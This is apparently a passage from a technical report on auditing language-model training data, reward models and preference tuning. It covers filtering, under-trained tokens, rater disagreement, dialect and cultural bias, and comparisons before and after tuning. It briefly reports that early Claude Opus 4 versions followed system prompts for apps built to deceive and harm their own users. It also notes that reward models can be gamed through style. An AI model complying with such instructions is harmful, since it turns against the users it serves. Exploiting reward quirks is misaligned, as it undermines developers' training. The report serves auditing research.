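The educational classifier partly rewards style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this and two similar classifiers, roughly 5% to 7% of the documents went from a score of two or lower to one that would pass a common cut-off of three. These figures are approximate because the rewriting probably also changed some of the content.

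If a filter rejects a page for its informal style, the model may still learn the same facts from a more formal page. The model could then be weak at understanding informal writing, which a test of factual knowledge would miss. The auditor should ask for the same facts in both styles.

### Relating frequency to accuracy

Kim and colleagues also tested whether word frequencies could explain the differences between their models. They compared each corpus with each benchmark using a measure called unigram cross-entropy:

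−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is that word's share of the corpus. The result is lower when the corpus uses the benchmark's words often. For the largest models, this measure ranked the three corpora in the same order as model accuracy did on all eight benchmarks that the researchers compared in detail. Every corpus contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, so how often the words appeared mattered more than whether they appeared at all.

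The three corpora also differ in genre and in how their developers cleaned them, so the match alone does not prove that frequency was the cause. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment within single corpora. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how well their words matched seven target tasks, kept the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and trained a model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the target tasks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, while average accuracy on four other tasks showed no trend. This is much better evidence that the choice of text caused the gains, though documents with matching words probably also share subjects and phrasing.

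The measure alone is not sensitive enough to find a small blind spot. If a word makes up 1% of a benchmark, a tenfold drop in its frequency in the corpus raises the cross-entropy by 0.01 × log₂ 10, or about 0.033 bits. For a drug name that makes up one word in 100,000, the same drop adds only about 0.00003 bits. An auditor worried about drug names needs to calculate both the measure and the accuracy for drug questions alone.

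### Removing a subject on purpose

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with and without its medical text, and measured what the models lost when it was removed. They wanted to know whether filtering training data could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless substitute. The experiment also shows how cleanly removing data on a subject removes ability in that subject. One filter dropped whole documents. Another worked on single tokens and could replace the medical parts of a document with a placeholder while keeping the rest.

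The largest models trained on filtered text scored around chance on two medical exams. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in the humanities and in sciences outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. When the researchers asked common health questions, the filtered models gave some answers that broke down into repetition and others that were coherent but false.

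Loss on medical papers showed a difference between the two filtering methods that was mostly not visible in the exam scores. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as a filtered one. After document filtering, the largest model matched the loss of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, the figure was less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of model scored near chance on the two exams, so their scores had little room to fall further. The loss comparison may make token filtering look somewhat more effective than it is, because the method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens.

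The document filter was less effective mainly because documents on other subjects contain medical passages. Ordinary quality filters also work on whole documents, and they don't target a single subject, so the gaps they cause by accident are probably shallower than the ones in this experiment. An accidental filter is also like a deliberate one with a very high error rate, and when the researchers mislabelled some tokens on purpose, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

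The gap grew with model size, so a test on small models may understate the effect on large ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

### What a model card can establish

Outsiders seldom have a matched pair of models, and usually have only one released model and a short description of its data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training data of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as mostly English text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". The larger model scored 92.5% without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its model card also reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks for facts about people. These results include the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model answered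 wrongly.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b's rates of correct and incorrect answers add up to 95%, so the model apparently declined only one question in twenty. OpenAI published this weakness, so it is not a blind spot, but a user who had seen only the mathematics score would not have expected it.

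OpenAI attributes the difference from its earlier model o4-mini to size, because smaller models know fewer facts. Comparing the two gpt-oss models supports this, since the smaller one did almost as well on the AIME (91.7%) but got less than half as many SimpleQA questions right. The training focus on science and code may also have contributed, but the model card doesn't show whether it did, because it includes no model of the same size trained on a broader mix.

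The results by language also suggest that the training data had an effect. On a translated test of general knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 2.1 points below o4-mini in Spanish, 8.4 in Yoruba and 9.0 in Swahili. One would expect this pattern from a mostly English corpus, although the two models may differ in many other ways.

*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an independent evaluation, reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss models were competent in mathematics and physics but struggled in the humanities and professional subjects, and linked this to the training data. But its results are doubtful. It gave gpt-oss-120b 66% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the smaller model 69%, while OpenAI reported 85.9% for the larger model even at its lowest reasoning setting. The 20-point gap and the smaller model's higher score suggest a problem with how the evaluators ran the test.

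### Gaps that show in the weights

Developers can find some gaps by examining a model's weights, without access to the training data. These gaps involve the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which developers usually build separately from a smaller collection of text. If a string is common in that collection but rare in the training data, it gets its own token, but the model rarely sees that token during training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these tokens under-trained. When a prompt contains one, the model may produce nonsense or an unrelated word.

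Land and Bartolo find such tokens through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Weight decay also shrinks all the numbers slightly at each training step, so the embedding of an unseen token drifts towards zero. Other models use the same embeddings for input and output, and training moves the embeddings of all unseen tokens in a similar direction. The auditor averages the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, then looks for other tokens whose embeddings point the same way.

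The final step is to prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% even when it is clearly the right answer. Land and Bartolo checked the method on an early OLMo model with public training data, and the embeddings correlated closely with how often each token had appeared. They found 175 under-trained tokens when they tested only the top 2%, and 191 when they tested the whole vocabulary. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary is under-trained.

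Models have more under-trained tokens when their tokenizer was trained on different data from the model. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same corpus, and the model had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo used the same tokenizer but was trained on a different corpus, and it had more than 170.

The list of tokens can hint at what the training data lacked. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applied the method to three coding models. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most of the under-trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts. In StarCoder2, 44% were variable names or parts of them, which probably came from a few large code repositories.

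Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens with very small embeddings in gpt-oss, or 0.5% of its vocabulary. Some are harmless, such as reserved tokens and bytes that never occur in valid text. GPT-5's weights are secret, but it uses the same basic vocabulary, so gpt-oss can help outsiders find its weak spots. For example, when asked to repeat one string of Cyrillic letters, GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam.

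Tests of behaviour alone give much higher counts. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of their vocabulary. Most of these failures probably don't come from missing data. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version on 12.4%, although both share a vocabulary. When given the same strings split into different tokens, the models passed an average of 85% of the items they had failed, so in those cases they could handle the text but not the particular token.

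Developers can't tell from a model's weights that a subject was missing from its training data if the subject's vocabulary is made of common tokens. For example, if the name of a rare disease consists of three familiar word pieces, all three will have normal embeddings even if the model has never read about the disease.

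## Auditing the preference data and the reward model

An auditor can check the preference data by counting the prompts by language, topic and setting, recording who rated the answers, and measuring how much the raters disagreed. The auditor can then test the reward model by using it to score pairs of answers that differ in one feature. For a model tuned with DPO, the auditor can use the language model from before and after tuning in place of a reward model, because DPO in effect scores an answer by how much tuning raised its probability.

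### Counting the prompts

Developers often merge public datasets, so an audit starts by counting the samples from each source. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes *RLHFlow*, an open mix of about 796,000 samples from eight datasets. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated rather than people, supplies 43% of the mix, so a gap in its prompts would affect much of the data.

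Datasets also differ in topic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared conversations in which users made a claim, using three datasets. In HH-RLHF, an early set of human comparisons from Anthropic, most claims were about facts. Community Alignment, a newer dataset, had relatively more claims about morality, relationships and how users saw themselves. Training a reward model only on HH-RLHF would give it fewer examples of these topics.

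Dialects are even rarer. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran dialect detectors over the preference prompts for two open models and flagged 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo 2 and 0.64% for Tülu 3. The true shares are probably lower, because the detectors produced too many false positives on users' requests.

The count by setting records whether each conversation includes tools, long documents or a system prompt, meaning instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes what can happen when one setting is missing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 normally refused harmful requests, but they often complied when a system prompt told them to, even in extreme cases. Anthropic called this the most concerning issue it found in testing the model. One test used system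 prompts for apps that would deceive and harm their own users, and early versions complied almost every time.

While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. A count of training examples by setting would have shown zero with such prompts before training began. But Anthropic did not think the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several different changes to its fine-tuning methods to correct the behaviour. The final model complied very rarely, and generally only when a tester had also written much of its answer.

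Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely but not entirely to the same problem. It had no Apollo results for the final model and relied on its own tests of similar scenarios.

### Recording who rated the answers

The auditor next records where the raters live, which languages they speak, how many comparisons each one made and what instructions they received. Outsiders can seldom do this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's first Gemini report mentioned considering raters' gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" but did not make clear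 whether these initiatives included the preference data.

Community Alignment has a fuller record of its raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the 3,603 raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and were told to give their own opinions rather than apply a rubric. The median rater completed 26 conversations, but one completed 249. Developers can count raters as well as comparisons to see whether a few busy people supplied most of the data for a small group.

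If a language model did the rating, the auditor records which one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models give higher scores to the writing style of some model families, and that these families also dominate widely used open preference data. A model in training can then score well by using that style instead of improving its answers.

A tuned model may also be a poor substitute for people whose preferences its own training did not cover. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compared the activations of small models as they read preferred and rejected answers. On standard datasets, tuning moved the two groups further apart. On PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the groups were distinct in the base model but much closer together, or indistinguishable, after tuning. This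 evidence is indirect because distances between activations do not measure how accurately a model judges answers.

### Measuring disagreement

To measure disagreement, several people must rate the same answers. Galatolo and Beloucif report that raters agree on about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, when guessing would produce 50%. If each rater chooses the more popular answer with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 63% agreement implies that *p* is about 0.75. If all comparisons were equally contested, raters would therefore split about three to one on each.

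Some disagreement among raters is only inconsistency, which auditors can estimate by asking the same person the same question twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, which reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Auditors who remove such raters should check that they do not come mostly from one group, or the removal itself could create a gap.

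Other disagreements remain because more than one answer is acceptable. Malaysia's independence, for instance, can date from 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. When a rater has to choose one answer, the data cannot show that both were acceptable.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. If a developer had kept only the most popular answer to each prompt, the third answer would have been kept for 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it for 73.

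The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning at least two of three votes, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. Chua and colleagues found that participants who accepted more answers did not tend to choose less popular ones, but random acceptance would also produce that result. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, one accepted answer interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. A larger study with more raters per prompt could distinguish real agreement on several answers from a general willingness to accept them.

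### What one score does to disagreement

Most reward models turn their scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B. Solving for the difference in scores gives *r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every rater chose A 70% of the time, or if 70% of raters always chose A and 30% always chose B. In the second case, the 30% may be a distinct group of users, but developers couldn't tell that from the scores.

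During RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. A smaller β is a weaker penalty. If π₀ is the model before tuning, the best possible tuned model π gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

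Dividing this expression for A by the one for B gives the odds between the two answers:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, the term in square brackets is 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are e^(ln(7/3)/0.1), which equals (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The tuned model would almost always give the answer that the 70% majority prefers, so users in the other 30% would almost never see the one they prefer. This effect also narrows the tuned model's range of answers.

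The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, that training uses its scores without rescaling them, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible model. It also assumes that neither the prompt nor the reward model identifies the user's group. DPO has the same ideal solution under these assumptions.

Developers can reduce the effect with a stronger penalty. At β = 0.5 the odds fall to 5.4 to 1, and at β = 1 they are 7 to 3, which matches the raters' split. But a stronger penalty also limits useful changes. With β = 1 and two equally likely starting answers, the tuned model would still give one of them 5% of the time even if 95% of raters rejected it. Stopping training early has a similar effect and drawback because it leaves the model somewhere between its starting odds and the ideal solution.

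The training algorithm also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of only 0.05, but its algorithm, GRPO, divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, so the formula does not give the odds for its models. This rescaling can make things worse for minorities because, if a prompt has only two distinct scores, a narrow gap between them has the same effect as a wide one.

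Another approach is to use more than one reward. Some methods fit separate rewards to different groups of users, or optimise for the group that the model serves worst. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adjusts a reward model towards a chosen culture. It used only English-language data and counted a preference as specific to a country if it disagreed with a global reward model. The researchers describe this as a convenient measure, not a test of authentic values. Such methods help only if the developer has data from the group and a way to tell which preferences apply to a user. Chua and colleagues add that a method can model diverse preferences and still select only one answer per prompt.

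### Scoring matched pairs

An auditor can find out which features a reward model favours by giving it two answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature, such as length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The pair consisted of these two rewrites, so other changes the language model made were less likely to affect the comparison.

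The auditor counts how often the model scores the altered answer higher and compares its choices with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each pair. The reward models and chatbots they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For the four reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% on lists, because people often preferred lists too. A model's strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't show a fault by itself.

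The training data partly explained the preference for lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. A reward model that learned only this tendency would score the answer with a list slightly higher every time. Counting how often that answer scored higher would then show a 100% preference, so auditors should also report the size of the score gap.

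### Dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with an answer that people should prefer and one they should reject. They then used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. All 17 models chose the right answer less often after translation, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

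One of their examples suggests how a translated test can mislead. The prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model correctly scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking after translation into dialect. Translation had introduced several dialect spellings into the refusal and left "1234" unchanged, so the model may have penalised the spellings without misunderstanding the request.

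Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same text in mainstream English and African American Language. With rule-based translations, every model scored mainstream English higher, usually by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs were mostly social media posts scored without a prompt, which is very different from how reward models are normally used. Even so, the different results make it likely that awkward translation caused part of the effect.

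*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave different average scores to the two versions. Pooled across models, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American Language on logic and planning problems, but all the effects were small. These gaps may not affect training, because the Bradley–Terry model compares answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every answer's score for one prompt changes none of the preferences. A better test would keep the prompt fixed and check whether the dialect changes which of two answers scores higher.

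Kou and colleagues measured how much DPO raised the probability of a reply in standard English and of the same reply in the user's variety of English. They took the difference between the two increases, then subtracted the same difference for a user who wrote in standard English. In all ten models, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American Language and Singlish (a variety spoken in Singapore), after adjusting for reply length and how likely each reply was before DPO.

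The team chose this analysis after registering its plans. In the registered analysis, the effect had the same direction in nine models but was clear in only two. Nine of the ten models belong to the related OLMo and Tülu families, so the ten results are not independent.

It is unclear whether a chatbot should reply in a user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language preferred a chatbot that used standard English. A reward model that picks worse answers for these speakers is therefore a clearer blind spot than one that favours replies in standard English.

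### Under-represented cultures

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each in a language associated with the culture. The reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. The best system, a large Qwen model used as a judge, averaged 76.5%, with 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic. The best conventional reward model averaged 73.0%, and Arabic was again its weakest language, at 67.6%. Prompts differ between cultures, so harder questions could explain part of these gaps, but reward models generally did worse and varied more in languages with less data.

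A smaller test used 100 items each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish to examine what the scores depended on. The researchers changed a cultural fact in an answer, which should change its score. Separately, they removed the culture's name, changed the language or rephrased the sentence, none of which should affect the score. Among five conventional reward models, the best one's scores changed most when the facts changed, while the other four models' scores changed more with the surface changes. Such models could reward an answer for mentioning a culture even when it gets facts about that culture wrong.

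The benchmark also helped predict the results of training. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model with each of 17 reward models, the reward models' benchmark scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the tuned models' cultural scores. Scores on a benchmark translated from general English prompts explained less than 10%. A developer choosing a reward model for users in Thailand or Egypt therefore needs to test it with questions about those cultures and cannot rely on translated general prompts.

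One diagnostic is not enough, however. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models in depth and found that the model with the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

### A reward for goblins

Matched pairs test only the features that someone has chosen. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers one way to find others, by summarising a preference dataset as readable principles that an auditor can inspect. Auditors may still miss very specific preferences, as OpenAI did.

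*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

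The words became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)).

OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with the words higher. The outputs were not strictly matched, because one that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. But the result gave OpenAI a specific reward to investigate, which the overall rise in mentions had not.

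OpenAI did not report that the unwanted goblin references made answers less accurate. They matter for auditing because no evaluation flagged them, and people noticed them because the word is conspicuous. If a reward slightly favoured leaving out a warning in one kind of medical answer, there might be no odd word to notice or search for.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because developers reuse model outputs as fine-tuning examples. Its staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

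OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so when employees saw goblins again in Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid mentioning them.

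## Comparing the model before and after preference tuning

A language model does not always acquire the biases of the reward model used to train it. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that the reward model for Starling, an open chat model, ranked countries in much the same order as Americans had in a 2023 Gallup poll. Starling did not adopt that order, and its ranking stayed close to its base model's. A developer therefore has to test the language model before and after tuning to find out what tuning changed.

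The developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after pretraining, after SFT and after preference tuning. It then gives all three checkpoints the same questions and compares their scores on each slice. Outsiders can do this only if the intermediate checkpoints are public. Olmo 3's are, but Meta did not release the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning for that model.

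### Reading the differences

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in three slices, and the three checkpoints get these scores:

| Slice | Questions | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English | 600 | 60% | 70% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 300 | 40% | 60% | 66% |
| Reading in Swahili | 100 | 50% | 48% | 34% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 53.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |

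The average score rises at both stages while the Swahili score falls. The drop of two questions during SFT is too small to mean anything. To judge the drop of 14 during preference tuning, the developer has to compare the answers to each question before and after. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If 34 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, that probability would be about 8%. A developer who checks 100 slices should expect about one result at the 1% level by chance, so a surprising drop needs a second test with new questions.

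A clear drop shows when the loss appeared but not what caused it. The cause could be the preference data, the tuning algorithm or the length of training, and SFT may have made the loss more likely by including too little Swahili. The model may also still understand the passages but reply in English or refuse to answer, which the developer can check by reading the answers. To find the cause, the developer has to repeat preference tuning several times with one thing changed, such as adding Swahili pairs.

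A slice's average can hide losses too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are lucky guesses. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer picks at random from *k* options, and its accuracy is *a* before tuning and *b* afterwards. There are *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions before tuning. The expected share that then turn wrong is

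(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1)

The formula is the same for changes in the other direction. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, it gives 3%. If 10% of answers changed each way, the model really lost about 7% of the questions and gained as many others, although its average accuracy stayed the same. The formula does not cover other randomness in a model's answers, which a developer can measure by running the same checkpoint twice.

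Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses, which were highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also produced substantial gains in mathematics. They warn that a model may still contain the knowledge needed for answers it no longer gives, and that many gains may come from knowledge already in the base model.

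### Giving the base model a fair test

Base models continue text, so one given a bare question may write another question instead of an answer. Its score would then be too low, and tuning would appear to have added an ability that was already there. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 benchmark of statistical knowledge, found that tuned models matched or beat their base models in every family tested, and that some task scores rose from zero. Those increases from zero may only mean that the tuned models had learned to answer in the required form.

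One remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts solved examples before the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the base Gemma-2-9B model's accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the test. The model still used the requested numbered steps in at most 22% of its answers, so few-shot prompts don't remove every difference in format.

Another remedy is likelihood scoring. The developer calculates the probability that the model assigns to each answer option and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. This method doesn't require the model to follow instructions, but it doesn't show whether the model would write the right answer for a user.

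Giving both models the same plain prompt can put the tuned one at a disadvantage, because it was trained with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. But using the template can also lower a result. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), a study of how models look up facts in a prompt, the main effect in one tuned Qwen model was 72.2% with a plain prompt and 48.0% with its chat template. The method used to generate answers also matters. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that tuned models did much worse than their base models on school mathematics when the prompt contained no examples, but better than them when it did. However, the base models used a different decoding method, so the result without examples doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

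The safest approach is to test each checkpoint in several formats. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested Qwen models in two formats and found that the tuned versions did better in both, though the margins changed. If performance on a slice of the test data drops after tuning with few-shot prompts, likelihood scoring and the chat template alike, the prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

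### Dialects, languages and opinions

Ryan and colleagues compared nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In one test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, and guessed the word. The base versions of Mistral guessed about 8% of the words correctly whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. After one supervised fine-tuning recipe, accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players, and preference tuning after that changed accuracy little.

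All three groups improved, but the largest gap between them grew from about one point to as much as 17. Ryan and colleagues conclude that SFT created the disparity. SFT may instead have revealed an existing disparity, because a base model that fails over 90% of the time has little room to do worse on one dialect than another. Few-shot prompts that raised the base model's score could help decide between these explanations.

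Performance in other languages mostly improved, even though the developers had aimed at English. On a multiple-choice reading test in nine languages, most scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. On a second test, which required written answers, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. The SFT data probably explains much of this difference, since about 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's.

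Every chat model got worse at writing answers in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Ryan and colleagues point out that Tülu's SFT data contained only 71 Bengali examples and Zephyr's contained none. But Tülu's Bengali score rose on the multiple-choice test, so the model may have had more trouble producing Bengali answers than understanding the text.

Later work supports the view that tuning can help many languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) tuned Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on preference data in several languages. The tuned version beat the original on average across 23 languages, though not necessarily in each one.

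Tuning also shifted the models' answers to opinion questions. On 245 survey questions, all the base models agreed more with Nigerian respondents than with American ones, while all the tuned models agreed more with the Americans. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to people in China and Jordan, but not relative to people in Germany or Australia.

### Tuning in one domain and testing in another

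Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well. RLHF produced better summaries than SFT in both domains, as judged by GPT-4, but the quality of both methods' summaries fell by about the same amount on news. RLHF's advantage was clearest in a second experiment, on following instructions, where it held up much better than SFT on the most unfamiliar inputs, instructions with several steps.

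Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the summarisation test with newer models and more methods. They compared SFT with five preference methods:

- DPO
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad
- ORPO, which combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage
- PPO, the algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF
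- GRPO, which scores several answers to a prompt against one another

They also moved from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from harmful requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. For summaries, the score is how often GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human reference. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
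|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |

On news, DPO did about as well as GRPO and 22 points better than SFT alone. Karouzos and colleagues call DPO brittle because its score was 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, compared with 3.8 points for GRPO, but its gap was wide because it had gained so much on Reddit. A developer looking for blind spots should compare the news score before and after tuning, since a wide gap can appear even when both scores have risen. The PPO results confirmed the earlier finding that RLHF beats SFT on news, but this time PPO made the model worse on Reddit.

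On the safety test, OLMo responded safely to 95.6% of the requests about violence after SFT on a larger model's answers. Adding DPO with pairs built from the same answers lowered the figure to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. Training OLMo only on cybercrime examples, using KTO without SFT, raised its score on violence from 48.2% to 76.5%.

Llama scored about 61% on cooking questions both before tuning and after being tuned on engineering answers with SFT and DPO. A second judge, told to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooks, lowered the tuned model's score by 3.8 points. When asked about the vegetables under a roasting turkey, the tuned model focused on dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. An ordinary judge can miss such a change because the answer is still sensible.

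Data from the new domain made more difference than the choice of method. Training on a larger model's news summaries gave the best news scores, and a tenth of those summaries worked about as well as all of them. SFT on the larger model's summaries of Reddit posts reached only 44.2% on news, so the larger model's skill was not the main reason. However, the judge was also a language model and may have favoured summaries written in a language model's style.

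*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT could match or beat reinforcement learning on altered decision-making tasks if the SFT data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. Poor results on unfamiliar inputs after SFT may therefore come from narrow data rather than from SFT itself.

### Measuring lost diversity

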